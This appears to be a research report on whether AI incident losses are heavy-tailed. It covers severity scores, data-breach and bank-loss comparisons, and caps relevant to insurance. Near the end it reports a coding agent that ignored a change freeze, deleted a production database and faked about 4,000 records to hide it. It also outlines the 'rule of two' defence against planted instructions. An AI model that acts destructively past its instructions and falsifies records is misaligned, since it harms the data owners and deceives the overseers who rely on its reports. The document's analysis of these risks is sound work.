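As written, the equation can't hold for a finite loss. As $y$ grows, the left side must approach zero, but the right side approaches the probability of crossing the threshold at all, which Perrier assumes is positive. The idea can still work, but the tail then depends on how damage changes with distance from the threshold. Perrier's formulas allow a negative or a positive exponent for this relationship, and the two produce very different tails.

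With a negative exponent, damage diverges near the threshold: $Y = (\theta - \theta_c)^{-m}$ for some $m > 0$. The loss then exceeds $y$ only if $\theta$ lies above the threshold by less than $y^{-1/m}$. If $\theta$ has a positive density $f(\theta_c)$ at the threshold,

$$P(Y > y) = P\left(0 < \theta - \theta_c < y^{-1/m}\right) \approx f(\theta_c)\,y^{-1/m}.$$

This is a power law with tail index $1/m$, even if $\theta$ is normally distributed or bounded. The earlier power law for output lengths arose similarly, from the density of stopping rates near zero.

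For example, let $\theta$ be equally likely to fall anywhere within one unit of the threshold, and let $m = 2/3$. The tail index is then 1.5, and the loss exceeds 100 with a probability of 1 in 2,000. This happens only if $\theta$ is less than 0.001 above the threshold. Crossing the threshold by a whole unit causes a loss of 1. This is strange for most of the risks Perrier has in mind. If $\theta$ measures an agent's autonomy or an attacker's strength, going far beyond the threshold should usually be worse than barely crossing it.

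Perrier's main example, called a fold, has a positive exponent instead. With $Y = (\theta - \theta_c)^m$,

$$P(Y > y) = P\left(\theta > \theta_c + y^{1/m}\right),$$

so $\eta(y)$ grows with $y$, contrary to the theorem's assumption. The loss has a power-law tail only if $\theta$ already has one. If the index of $\theta$ is $a$, the index of the loss is $a/m$. In the fold, $m = 1/2$, so if damage is proportional to the state of the system, an index of 1.5 for the parameter becomes 3 for the loss. A normally distributed parameter would produce a loss with a tail thinner than the normal distribution's. The threshold therefore makes the tail lighter in this example.

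The fold also lacks a jump. Perrier describes the system with the potential $x^3 - \theta x$, whose only stable state is $x = \sqrt{\theta/3}$. This state exists only for positive $\theta$ and starts from zero, so damage grows continuously from the threshold. Damage could still have a heavy tail if it rose steeply with $x$. For example, if damage grows as $x^4$ and $\theta$ is exponentially distributed, the loss has a stretched exponential distribution.

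Cascades are a more natural example of damage that diverges near a threshold. Suppose that each compromised agent compromises $R$ others on average. If $R$ is below 1, a cascade that starts with one agent reaches $1/(1-R)$ agents on average, which is 10 for $R = 0.9$ and 100 for $R = 0.99$. If $R$ varies between incidents and has a positive density just below 1, this average has a power-law tail with index 1. If $R$ exceeds 1, the cascade can spread until it runs out of agents. Unlike in the first version of Perrier's model, the damage increases as $R$ rises further above the threshold. It is not known whether real agents ever come close to $R = 1$ outside a shared test environment.

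### Why severity scores don't give a tail index

The largest public collection of severity ratings comes from the AI Incident Tracker of the MIT AI Risk Repository. The tracker uses a language model to classify reports that experts and members of the public submit to the AI Incident Database. The June 2026 export contains 1,498 incidents. Each incident has 30 scores, one for each combination of ten types of harm (such as physical, financial and environmental) and three pathways (direct, indirect and inferred), for a total of 44,940. Scores run from 0 to 5, and the repository's *Harm Taxonomy* describes 1 as negligible and 5 as catastrophic.

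A tail index depends on ratios between sizes, but an ordinal score gives only their order. An incident scored 5 could be twice as bad as one scored 4, or a thousand times as bad.

The tail index implied by the direct financial scores depends on how large a loss each score represents. Of the 1,498 incidents, 1,166 have a score of 1 and ten have a score of 5. If the other 322 all score between 2 and 4, then 332 incidents score at least 2, and about one in 33 of these scores 5. If the smallest loss that counts as a 5 is ten times the smallest that counts as a 2, a power law through these two points has an index of 1.5. If it is 100 times as large, the index is 0.76, and if it is 1,000 times as large, the index is 0.51. A power law has a finite mean only if its index is above 1, so the same counts are compatible with a finite or an infinite mean.

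If the dollar boundaries between scores were known, researchers could fit a power law to the number of incidents at each score. The MIT scale adds measurable criteria to an earlier taxonomy from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, so a rough fit may be feasible for some types of harm. That fit would still have a serious weakness, because a score of 5 covers every catastrophic loss, however large, and those losses matter most for the tail.

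The scores also contain errors. MIT AI Risk Repository staff report that their language model agrees with the consensus of human experts about as well as two independent experts agree with each other, but experts may not agree very well. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that curators of the AI Incident Database often rate the same incident's severity differently because the reports are incomplete. There are only ten direct financial scores of 5, so a few mistakes would substantially change the top of the distribution.

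### What do concentration indices measure?

Ordinal scores can still support other statistics. Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, computed two kinds from the June 2026 export. One is AIH, a measure from *AI Harmonics* that rises as a category's scores shift towards the upper end of the scale. The other kind extends the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality, to several dimensions. For each type of harm, they counted the incidents at each level from 1 to 5 in each pathway, then measured how unevenly the counts were spread across the levels.

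| Type of harm | AIH, direct harm | Distance-based Gini | Volume-based Gini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental | 0.250 | 0.461 | 0.658 |
| Physical | 0.273 | 0.438 | 0.626 |
| Financial | 0.306 | 0.391 | 0.542 |
| Privacy | 0.311 | 0.378 | 0.537 |
| Malicious content | 0.359 | 0.359 | 0.499 |

Environmental harm has the highest Gini indices of the ten harm types because nearly all the incidents are rated at the same negligible level. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Harm Severity* page, only one incident has a direct environmental score above 1. If all 1,498 incidents had the same score in all three pathways, the distance-based index would be 0.462, whether that score was 1 or 5.

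Most scores in every category are low, so a category with more severe incidents has a more even spread and a lower Gini index. The volume-based index ranks all ten types of harm in exactly the reverse order of direct AIH. Giudici and colleagues suggest that categories with high Gini indices may deserve a closer look when setting priorities, but warn that a high value doesn't by itself indicate greater severity, prevalence or numbers of people affected. The warning deserves more weight than the suggestion, because the types of harm with high values in these data are mostly those with the fewest severe cases.

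These indices also can't be converted into a tail index, because Giudici and colleagues measured inequality between the numbers of incidents at each level, not between the sizes of losses. For monetary losses that follow a Pareto distribution, the ordinary Gini index is $1/(2\alpha - 1)$. A value of 0.46 would imply $\alpha \approx 1.6$ only if it measured inequality between the sizes of such losses.

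AIH is the more useful guide to where severe cases are common, but its ranking depends on the database. *AI Harmonics* used a different collection of incidents, AIAAIC, and ranked political and physical harms highest. In the MIT export, physical harm has the fourth-lowest direct AIH of the ten types. The two studies used different categories and annotators, so their rankings aren't directly comparable, but the difference suggests caution about treating either ranking as a fact about AI.

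### Which incidents enter the databases?

A database built from voluntary submissions and press coverage over-represents visible, newsworthy incidents. The June 2026 export lists 567 incidents under malicious actors and 314 under failures and limitations of AI systems. The most common purpose of the systems involved is generating deepfake videos, which are made to be seen by the public. A company that loses money because an agent corrupted its accounts, however, has good reasons not to disclose the loss.

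Missing incidents could make the tail look heavier or lighter than it is. If journalists are more likely to report larger losses, the records contain too few small incidents and the tail looks too heavy, as in the earlier example of outbreaks missing from the pandemic record. If companies settle their largest losses in private, the tail looks too light. For example, if the chance of recording a loss of size $x$ falls as $x^{-0.3}$, a true tail index of 1.1 appears as 1.4. Both probably happen, for different kinds of incident, so we can't correct the bias without knowing more about which incidents are missing.

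The bias may also change over time. Trout and colleagues expect more reports as public attention to AI grows, but fewer reports per incident as failures become routine, and they suspect the second effect is much stronger. Lawsuits are a partial alternative to press reports because they often involve a sum of money, but the amount claimed can differ from the actual loss, many cases settle privately, and others take years to resolve.

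### Are the tails getting thicker?

Trout and colleagues argue that AI risk shows signs of "thickening tails", even as incidents become rarer relative to use. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance firm that also produced the analysis of incident rates. It has a commercial interest in the subject, although the report is quite open about the weaknesses of its data.

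Its incident index combines public incident reports, lawsuits, and figures from OpenAI and Anthropic on banned accounts and harmful content. The usage index combines numbers of users and messages, tokens processed, and business spending. From 2023 to 2025, incidents rose about 3.8-fold (roughly 100% a year) and usage rose about 19-fold (roughly 350% a year), so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%.

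The ratio still fell in 44 of 45 cases when Trout and colleagues removed each series and each pair of series in turn. But there are only three annual data points, and the incident index mixes harms that happened with harms that companies prevented. A company that bans more accounts because its detection has improved would raise the index even if nothing else had changed. Trout and colleagues also state that the ratio doesn't show how losses are distributed, so it isn't evidence for or against a heavy tail.

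The evidence for thicker tails consists mostly of individual cases. In 2022, for example, an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy. Trout and colleagues think the recent wrongful-death suits could each settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars. They also cite a 2025 lawsuit by Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, which blames false claims by Google's AI search feature for the loss of contracts worth tens of millions.

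But the largest incident on record tends to grow with the number of incidents. For a power law, the typical maximum of $n$ incidents grows as $n^{1/\alpha}$. If incidents double every year, there are eight times as many after three years, and with $\alpha = 1.5$ the typical yearly maximum is $8^{2/3} = 4$ times as large, even though the tail hasn't changed. The next table shows the growth for several tails, starting from 100 incidents a year.

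| Tail of a single incident | Growth of the typical maximum, twice as many incidents | Eight times as many incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1.1 times | 1.4 times |
| Lognormal (s = 1.5) | 1.4 times | 2.7 times |
| Power law, α = 1.5 | 1.6 times | 4 times |
| Power law, α = 1.1 | 1.9 times | 6.6 times |
| Power law, α = 0.8 | 2.4 times | 13 times |

Even an exponential distribution produces rising records. If the number of real incidents grew 3.8-fold from 2023 to 2025, as the index did, the typical yearly maximum would have grown 2.4-fold with a tail exponent of $\alpha = 1.5$.

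The losses in the cases Trout and colleagues list grew by much more than that. Suppose the airline's refund was worth $1,000 and the solar company's lost contracts were worth $10 million, or 10,000 times as much. With $\alpha = 1.5$, the number of incidents would have to grow a millionfold to produce that rise. So if these were the largest losses of their years, severity must have increased, or the tail must be far heavier than $\alpha = 1.5$ implies.

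The listed examples probably weren't the largest losses of their years. They come from chatbots and similar systems, which had only begun to spread in 2022, and nothing indicates that the refund was the largest loss even among those. The MIT tracker, which also covers older kinds of automation, includes a 2018 incident that harmed airline passengers and crew and has a direct physical score of 4. The list also compares a refund the airline had to pay with damages a plaintiff alleges and settlements nobody has agreed to yet. A fair test would compare each year's largest actual losses for the same kind of system, along with the number of incidents.

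Losses can also grow without a fall in the tail index. If companies trust agents with bigger transactions, every loss might become four times as large. With $\alpha = 1.5$, this makes a loss above any given high amount eight times as likely, the same as having eight times as many incidents, and the index stays at 1.5. The effect of a fall in the index from 1.5 to 1.1, however, grows with the size of the loss. A loss above 1,000 times the minimum becomes 16 times as likely, and a loss above a million times the minimum becomes 250 times as likely. An insurer could account for larger transactions by scaling its estimates, but not for a lower index, which would change the shape of the tail.

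Trout and colleagues have a better argument about what AI systems could do in future. They cite research in which capabilities improved faster than reliability, and Anthropic's Mythos models, which can find and exploit unknown security flaws in every major operating system and browser. This is decent evidence that the worst possible incident is getting worse, and so that any cap on severity is rising, but weaker evidence about how often incidents come near the cap. Trout and colleagues write only that the loss distribution "could become" heavy-tailed if little is done to control extreme risks.

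Researchers have measured changes in the tail for other risks. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (2019) found that the tail index for hacked records fell from 0.6–0.7 before 2007 to 0.3–0.4 after 2015, and *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) found a heavier tail for nuclear accidents after 1980 than before. For AI, an analyst would need just over 80 losses above the threshold in each period to have an even chance of detecting a fall in the index from 1.5 to 1.1.

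### Is there a published tail estimate for AI losses?

No research preprint appears to estimate the severity distribution of AI incidents, whether measured by money lost or people affected. Insurers may have private estimates, but they face the same shortage of data. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), which proposes a way to price insurance for AI agents, states that systematic claim histories don't exist yet. It instead uses severities from scenarios and checks their scale against outside loss records, mainly from cyber incidents and software failures.

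Other models assume a heavy tail. In *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025), Perrier starts from a known distribution for a similar task without AI, such as warehouse picking by conventional robots. With a small probability $\varepsilon$, the model replaces the outcome with a draw from a generalised Pareto distribution with a positive shape $\xi$. Experts choose $\varepsilon$ and $\xi$, and analysts can revise them as data arrive. Far enough out, the tail follows the Pareto part. Halving $\varepsilon$ halves the chance of an extreme outcome but leaves the tail index at $1/\xi$, so the experts' choice of $\xi$ determines whether the mean is finite.

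*Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026), a simulation of AI adoption, applies a multiplier of 12 to losses above a catastrophe threshold. This multiplier also raises premiums, through a factor of $1 + 12 \times 0.13 = 2.56$. The simulation varies the general size of losses but keeps the multiplier fixed. Doubling the multiplier to 24 would raise the factor to 4.12, so the assumption about the tail strongly affects premiums.

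Such models can be useful for exploring what would follow from a heavy tail, as long as nobody cites their output as evidence that AI losses have one. *R-BED* is stricter, allowing tail measures only if there is a defensible loss distribution and otherwise calling for stress scenarios, such as the failure of a shared component.

Missing loss figures and unrecorded incidents are bigger obstacles than the number of known incidents. If each of the 1,498 incidents in the MIT export had a reliable dollar figure, the largest tenth would give about 150 exceedances. At $\alpha = 1.5$, the standard error of the estimate would be about 0.12, small enough to show that the mean is finite and the variance infinite, provided that the sample was representative and the tail followed a power law. Trout and colleagues propose an incident database that would record estimated losses and combine public reports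 with insurers' private data, which could help fill both gaps.

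## What do losses from comparable risks suggest?

Without loss records for AI, analysts can borrow a severity distribution from a risk with better records. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* calls this a "lookalike distribution". Candidates include data breaches, bank losses, nuclear accidents, terrorist attacks and wars. Most published tail indices for these risks are below 1, which would imply an infinite mean without a cap. But researchers disagree about the tail even for the same risk, so a tail borrowed for AI is uncertain too.

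### How a lookalike distribution works

Perrier's first method is the mixture described earlier, in which experts add a small probability $\varepsilon$ of a generalised Pareto extreme with shape $\xi$. If $B$ is the loss or delay without AI and $Z$ is the extreme, the outcome $T$ with AI has the survival function

$$P(T > t) = (1-\varepsilon)\,P(B > t) + \varepsilon\,P(Z > t).$$

The second method starts with the distribution without AI and adds no tail to it. Analysts refit the distribution as AI data arrive and switch to another family of distributions if a goodness-of-fit test rejects the first.

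New data correct the estimate of $\varepsilon$ much sooner than the estimate of $\xi$. With $\varepsilon$ at 2%, which Perrier uses as an example, 1,000 runs contain about 20 extreme cases. If the analyst can recognise them, that is enough to estimate $\varepsilon$ to within about a quarter of its value. But 20 cases are too few to estimate $\xi$ well, since even the 25 exceedances in the earlier example were compatible with anything from an exponential tail to an infinite mean. The forecast will therefore depend heavily on the borrowed shape for a long time.

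Perrier tries the method on a simulated supply chain with three stages: demand forecasting, warehouse picking and delivery. In one version, using AI at every stage cuts the chance of a total above 30 from 17% to 5%, but raises the average of the worst 5% of totals from 50 to 63. This trade-off comes from the assumed distributions and isn't evidence about real AI. One of those distributions also looks like a mistake. The simulation draws rare, extreme forecasting errors from a lognormal with a mean of 3.7, while ordinary errors have a standard deviation of 10. Although the lognormal is heavy-tailed, its scale is so small that the "extreme" errors are usually smaller than the ordinary ones.

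Research on cyber losses splits the distribution in a similar way. Eling and Wirfs (2015), in *Modelling and Management of Cyber Risk*, fit a generalised Pareto to losses above a threshold and a common loss distribution, such as the exponential, below it. Eling and Wirfs (2019), in *What are the actual costs of cyber risk events?*, use the same approach to separate "cyber risks of daily life" from "extreme cyber risks". *Cyber Risk Taxonomies* (2024) lets the tail's parameters vary with the characteristics of the event. These papers estimate the shape of the tail from loss records, whereas a similar model for AI has to take it from elsewhere.

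The tail index is the easiest parameter to borrow from comparable risks because it doesn't change when every loss is multiplied by the same factor. The scale, frequency and cap have to come from other sources.

### Do data breaches follow a power law or a lognormal?

Data breaches are probably the best-documented risk that resembles AI incidents. Researchers usually measure their size by the number of personal records exposed.

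In *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, Maillart and Sornette (2008) analysed 956 data breaches from 2000 to 2008, mainly in the United States. Above about 70,000 records, breach sizes followed a power law with a tail index of 0.7 ± 0.1 over more than three orders of magnitude. A stretched exponential, which has one more parameter, fit significantly better only when they included breaches below that threshold.

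Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016), in *Hype and heavy tails*, fitted more than 20 distributions to 2,253 American data breaches of all sizes. Only the lognormal passed a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. They consider Maillart and Sornette's power law indistinguishable from the tail of their own lognormal. But passing the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is weak evidence about the tail, as it was for the lengths of AI answers, and Edwards and colleagues report that the largest breaches, above a million records, deviate from the fitted curve.

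The two papers interpret the smaller breaches differently. Maillart and Sornette think the power law fails below 70,000 records because most small thefts never enter the database. They estimate that malicious software exposes about 50 million Americans to identity theft on their own computers, yet the database contains almost no thefts involving only a few identities. If they are right, a lognormal fitted to breaches of all sizes partly describes which breaches get reported. But an infected home computer differs from a breach at a company or a hospital, so their estimate is only weak evidence that small breaches at organisations are missing.

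Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette (2015), in *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy*, studied 619 breaches worldwide, each of more than 50,000 records, reported between 2007 and April 2015. They found that a truncated power law fitted the breach sizes best, with an index that fell from 0.57 to 0.37 over the period. They estimated the maximum possible breach at about 200 million records.

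That maximum was too low by a factor of 15. *Time dynamics of cyber risk* (Eling, Ibragimov and Ning, 2023) describes a 2013 breach of nearly 3 billion Yahoo accounts. The breach happened before Wheatley and colleagues made their estimate, but its full size became public only in 2017. With an index this low, the cap largely determines the mean. In Wheatley and colleagues' model for 2015, the average large breach is about 6 million records, and raising the cap to 3 billion would make it about 32 million. They warned that their limit might not hold, noting that Facebook alone held data on 1.4 billion users. The size of the largest database would have been a better guide to the cap than the largest breaches on record.

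### Why do the studies disagree?

The tail index depends heavily on whether losses are measured in records or dollars. Large breaches cost less per record than small ones, partly because criminals need a long time to exploit so much data. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* cites one estimate that cost grows as the 0.76 power of the number of records for moderate breaches, and another, from a study that included larger breaches, that it grows as the 0.3 power. If cost grows as the power $c$ of the number of records, a tail index of $\alpha$ for records becomes $\alpha/c$ for dollars. An index of 0.7 for records then becomes 0.9 under the first estimate, which gives an infinite mean, or 2.3 under the second, which gives a finite variance. Costs also vary by about a factor of five between breaches of the same size, but this doesn't affect the index if the variation is the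 same at all sizes.

Data on actual financial losses don't settle how heavy the tails are. Eling and colleagues used three databases and found infinite means in most cases. But the largest database, from the data company Advisen, had a known financial loss for only 5,789 of 111,253 incidents. Another, SAS OpRisk, leaves out losses below $100,000. Malicious incidents are more expensive than negligent ones in Advisen but less expensive in SAS, which Eling and colleagues attribute to the mix of incidents in each database. They also cite a study in which a light-tailed gamma distribution fitted better than the heavy-tailed alternatives.

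Studies also differ on whether breaches are getting worse. Edwards and colleagues found no trend in size between 2005 and 2015. Their main model lets the centre of the distribution move over time but keeps its spread fixed, so it could easily miss a change confined to the tail. They also checked breaches of at least 500,000 records separately and found no trend, though with only 214 cases. Wheatley and colleagues estimated that the tail index fell by 0.025 a year, with a standard error of 0.01.

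Both findings could be roughly right. In Eling and colleagues' data, the tail index fell for malicious incidents and stayed level or rose for negligent ones, but the overall distribution didn't shift significantly because small incidents also became more numerous. The median and the tail can move separately, so a study of typical losses is weak evidence about extreme ones.

Large jumps in yearly totals are weak evidence of a trend. In simulations by Edwards and colleagues that assumed no trend, the number of exposed records rose by 282% from one year to the next in 17.6% of cases. A burst of AI losses in a single year could also occur without a trend.

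Missing and late reports add uncertainty. Wheatley and colleagues had to leave out nearly 40% of the events in their data because their sizes were unknown. In an older database, breaches submitted before 2010 had occurred on average about 550 days before they were submitted. Eling and colleagues used the introduction of American breach-notification laws to test for selection bias and found no strong evidence of it. This is reassuring about which incidents enter the data, but it doesn't help with an incident like Yahoo's, whose size nobody outside the company knew for years.

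### How far apart are the forecasts for a 1-in-100-year breach?

The lognormal and the power law can give similar forecasts for ordinary breaches but very different ones for extreme breaches. Edwards and colleagues fitted a lognormal to malicious breaches, with a median of 3,141 records and a standard deviation of about 3.3 for the logarithm of size. They estimate 0.2 such breaches a day, or 73 a year.

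The Hill estimator gives a tail index of 0.55 for breaches above 50,000 records in a large sample from this lognormal. Wheatley and colleagues obtained a similar index, 0.51, by fitting a power law with no maximum and no trend to real breaches above the same threshold. The next table compares the lognormal with a power law that has an index of 0.55 and the same number of breaches above 50,000 records.

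| Average time between breaches this large | Lognormal | Power law (α = 0.55) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4.3 million records | 6.7 million | 1.5 |
| 10 years | 58 million | 450 million | 8 |
| 100 years | 480 million | 30 billion | 64 |

The forecasts for a typical year's largest breach differ by about 50%, but those for the 1-in-100-year breach differ by a factor of 64. A breach of 30 billion records is hardly plausible, since no single organisation is likely to hold so many. The power law must therefore end below that. If it ended at the maximum in the 2015 model of Wheatley and colleagues, 224 million records, the 1-in-100-year breach would be just under that figure and less than half the lognormal forecast. A heavier-tailed family can therefore give the lower forecast if its cap is low enough.

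The gap is smaller when measured in money. If cost grows as the number of records raised to the power 0.76, the 1-in-100-year losses differ by a factor of about 23. With a power of 0.3, the factor is only 3.5. An insurer might find the second gap manageable, but it would first need to know which relationship holds for breaches larger than any in its data.

Ten years of data can't reliably distinguish the two curves. Under the fitted lognormal, about 156 of the 781 malicious breaches would exceed 50,000 records. An analyst would need about 220 breaches above that size for an even chance of a significant likelihood-ratio test, by the same rough calculation used earlier for the narrower lognormal.

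The Yahoo breach counts against the lognormal. A malicious breach of 3 billion records should occur about once in 1,000 years under the lognormal and once in 28 years under the power law. But this is a single event, noticed because it was extreme. Refitting the lognormal to data that include it would also bring the two forecasts somewhat closer together.

A forecast can also prove accurate without confirming the tail. In mid-2018, *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* gave a median forecast of 0.5 billion records for American hacking breaches over the next six months, with a 5% chance of more than 7 billion. The actual total was close to the median. This supports the middle of the forecast, but a model with a much thinner tail could have had the same median.

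### Can bank losses have an infinite mean?

The same dispute arose earlier over operational losses at banks, such as fraud, system failures and processing errors. In *The modelling of operational risk* (2004), Marco Moscadelli of the Bank of Italy analysed about 47,000 losses from 89 banks. He fitted a generalised Pareto distribution to the largest losses in each of eight business lines. The shape parameter $\xi$ ranged from 0.85 for asset management to 1.39 for commercial banking (tail indices of about 1.2 and 0.7). In six of the eight lines, $\xi$ was above 1, so the fitted mean was infinite.

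Johanna Nešlehová, Paul Embrechts and Valérie Chavez-Demoulin responded in 2006 with *Infinite-mean models and the LDA for operational risk*, which warns against using such fits mechanically. One problem is that when the mean is infinite, pooling risks can increase the capital a bank needs. Suppose a bank has two independent risks with the same power-law tail, and wants enough capital to cover all but the worst one year in a thousand. Covering each risk separately takes twice the capital needed for one. Covering them together takes about $2^{1/\alpha}$ times the capital for one, which is 1.6 times when $\alpha = 1.5$ but 2.4 times when $\alpha = 0.8$.

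They also warn that a few losses of a different kind can produce the infinite mean. For example, suppose 95% of losses have a tail index of 2 and the other 5% an index of 0.8, all with a minimum of 1. In a large sample, the Hill estimator gives 1.86 for all losses, 1.19 for those above 10 and 0.84 for those above 100. An analyst who reports only the last figure might conclude that the whole business has an infinite mean, although one type of loss is responsible. It would be more useful to find out what the largest losses have in common and model them separately.

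This is good advice, but it doesn't remove the tail. In the example, the 5% of losses still have an infinite mean and dominate any large total. Taleb and Cirillo would instead keep the low tail index and add a known maximum, which gives a finite shadow mean. A bank can set that maximum more easily than an AI developer because its shareholders can't lose more than the bank is worth, though losses to its customers and creditors may exceed that amount.

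### Nuclear accidents, terrorism and war

Nuclear accidents have an even heavier tail. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* compiled 174 incidents and accidents since 1946 and estimated a tail index of 0.55 for damage after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Fukushima caused about 60% of all the damage. The paper also found evidence of "dragon kings", events even larger than the power law for the other events would predict. After 1979, moderate damage became less common while the tail became heavier. Safety measures that stop most accidents early could have this effect, because the few accidents that get past them are the worst.

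Deaths from terrorism have a lighter tail. Aaron Clauset, Maxwell Young and Kristian Skrede Gleditsch found a power law with an index of about 1.4 in *On the frequency of severe terrorist events* (2007). In *Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data*, Clauset and colleagues obtained the same index from the attacks that killed at least 12 people in a dataset of 9,101 deadly attacks, but couldn't rule out a lognormal. Clauset and Ryan Woodard later estimated an 11% to 35% chance, depending on how they modelled the tail, that at least one attack as deadly as those of 11 September 2001 would occur between 1968 and 2007. These estimates differ much less than those for data breaches, partly because they are of a probability and not the size of a loss.

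Clauset and colleagues fitted an index of 0.7 to battle deaths as a share of the warring populations. Cirillo and Taleb also estimated an index below 1, using two thousand years of wars, in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*. Historians' casualty figures for ancient wars are very rough, but an error that multiplies deaths by a similar factor in wars of every size leaves the index unchanged. Wars missing from the record are a more serious problem, as missing outbreaks were for the pandemic estimate.

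| Risk and study | Unit | Sample | Threshold | Tail index | Best-fitting family |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data breaches, Maillart and Sornette | Records | 956 | 70,000 | 0.7 | Power law |
| Data breaches, Edwards and colleagues | Records | 2,253 | None | Not estimated | Lognormal |
| Data breaches, Wheatley and colleagues | Records | 619 | 50,000 | 0.57 falling to 0.37 | Truncated power law |
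| Cyber losses, Eling and colleagues | Dollars and records | 5,789 losses in dollars, 90,821 in records (Advisen) | Chosen from the data | Below 1 in most cases | Power-law tail |
| Bank operational losses, Moscadelli | Euros | About 47,000 | Differs by business line | 0.7 to 1.2 | Generalised Pareto |
| Nuclear accidents, *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* | Dollars | 174 | About $20 million | 0.55 | Power law with outliers |
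| Terrorism, Clauset and colleagues | Deaths | 9,101 | 12 | 1.4 | Power law or lognormal |
| Wars, Clauset and colleagues | Deaths per 10,000 people | 115 | 2.1 | 0.7 | Power law |

The indices in the table can't be meaningfully averaged, because the units differ and researchers tend to choose risks already known for their disasters. The table is good evidence that infinite-mean fits are common for catastrophic risks, but much weaker evidence that AI losses follow the same pattern.

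### Which features carry over to AI?

Data breaches share several causes with AI incidents. Attackers choose their targets and adapt to defences, a flaw in one piece of software can expose many organisations, and a few organisations hold a large share of the data. This concentration of data may explain much of the heavy tail in breach sizes. Maillart and Sornette found that the largest breaches at organisations with $S$ employees grow roughly as $S^{1.3}$. If organisation sizes have a tail index of about 1, as they often do, and an attacker who gets in is about as likely to take nearly everything as to take a little, breach sizes should have a tail index of about $1/1.3 \approx 0.77$, compared with the measured value of 0.7.

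Wheatley and colleagues measured an organisation's size by its market value and found a weaker relationship. The largest breaches grew as $S^{0.66}$ and levelled off above $10 billion, while the chance of a breach grew as $S^{0.6}$. If organisation sizes again have an index of 1, the index across victims is $1 - 0.6 = 0.4$, because large firms are breached more often. The index for breach sizes is then $0.4/0.66 \approx 0.6$, which is again close to the measured value. Universities don't fit the pattern, as Edwards and colleagues found no significant correlation between a university's enrolment and the size of its breaches. On balance, though, breaches support the earlier argument that heavy-tailed exposure can make severity heavy-tailed.

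Breach costs are less applicable to AI incidents than breach sizes are. A thief needs time to exploit millions of stolen records, and customers can cancel their cards in the meantime. An AI agent that makes harmful transactions does the damage immediately, so its costs may grow in proportion to the number of people affected. In that case, the index for records would be a better guide than the higher index for dollars. But many AI failures, such as a wrong answer that the user notices, expose no secrets and are easy to reverse.

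Bank losses are the closest match for agents that handle money within a company. Both cases involve trusted access to payments, and small errors can accumulate before anyone notices them. But the banks in Moscadelli's data each had their own staff and systems, so their failures were closer to independent than those of companies that share one AI model. Banks also had long experience with transaction limits and separate approval for large payments, experience that many companies using agents may lack.

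Nuclear accidents are a useful comparison for AI systems with several layers of protection. After 1979, they became fewer and mostly milder, but the tail of the damage distribution got heavier. Recorded AI failures may follow the same pattern if monitoring stops most failures early. But a reactor accident happens at one site, and there are only a few hundred reactors, whereas developers can copy a faulty model to any number of places.

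Terrorism can be compared to deliberate misuse of AI because in both cases people are trying to cause harm. But its tail index of 1.4 reflects the weapons and organisations available between 1968 and 2006, and AI could change both. Wars resemble AI incidents mainly in that they can escalate and draw in others. The index for wars is a poor choice for an AI model because wars also depend on governments, armies and alliances, which have no counterpart in most software failures.

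An analyst could therefore use different comparable risks for different incidents, such as breaches for attacks through shared software and bank losses for mistaken payments. Combining these losses in one distribution would recreate the problem in the bank example, where the estimated tail index depended on the threshold. For each type of incident, calculating the result with several tail indices and with a lognormal is safer than adopting the best fit from another field.

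## What limits the harm from an AI incident, and what does that change for insurance?

Most published tail indices for comparable risks are below 1, and with an index that low, the expected loss depends on the cap. But several limits can apply to an AI incident, and some of them only determine who pays for the loss.

### Five limits, from smallest to largest

| Limit | What it holds down | Who bears a loss beyond it |
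|---|---|---|
| Permissions and spending authority | The harm itself, if software enforces them | Nobody, because the loss doesn't happen |
| Insurance policy limit | The insurer's payment | The insured company, then its victims |
| Assets of the liable company | The company's payment | Victims, other creditors and sometimes taxpayers |
| Exposed population | The number of people harmed | Nobody, unless the harm spreads further |
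| World wealth or population | The harm itself | Nobody is left to bear it |

A large technology company has far more assets than any AI policy would pay out, but a start-up's assets may be worth less than its policy limit.

Permissions reduce harm only if the system can't override them. Trout and colleagues describe a Replit coding agent that had been told to freeze all changes, but deleted a production database and then faked about 4,000 records to cover it up. The freeze was only an instruction, and the agent still had the access it needed to delete the database. They also describe the "rule of two", under which an agent may do at most two of three things: process untrusted input, read private data, and communicate externally or make important internal changes. An attacker who plants a malicious instruction then can't use the same agent to read private data and send it out.

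Like a token limit on each call, a limit on each action does not cap the total. An agent that can spend up to $1,000 per payment and makes 100 wrong payments an hour could spend $4.8 million in two days if nobody notices. Spending limits also don't prevent harms that involve no payment, such as leaked medical records.

A policy limit caps the insurer's loss but does not reduce the victims' loss. If an incident does $200 million of damage and the policy pays at most $50 million, somebody else bears the other $150 million. With a heavy tail, this excess is usually large. In the running Pareto example, losses above a limit average three times that limit, so the insurer pays only a third of the total for those losses, and at $\alpha = 1.1$ it pays an eleventh.

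The liable company's assets similarly limit the damages it pays, although no agreement sets the amount. This limit weakens the company's incentive to prevent the worst incidents. If a company is worth $100 million, a safeguard that stops incidents from growing beyond $100 million saves its owners nothing in damages, however much it saves everyone else. The company can lower the limit by running its agents through a subsidiary with few assets.

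The number of people exposed to an AI system limits how many it can harm, and a provider can reduce exposure by releasing updates gradually. Releasing an update to 1% of 100 million users puts one million people at risk instead of all of them. This helps with defects that show up during the trial, but not with those that go unnoticed until everyone has the update. A count of users can also understate exposure, since the victims of deepfakes or of a poisoned software package may never have used the system.

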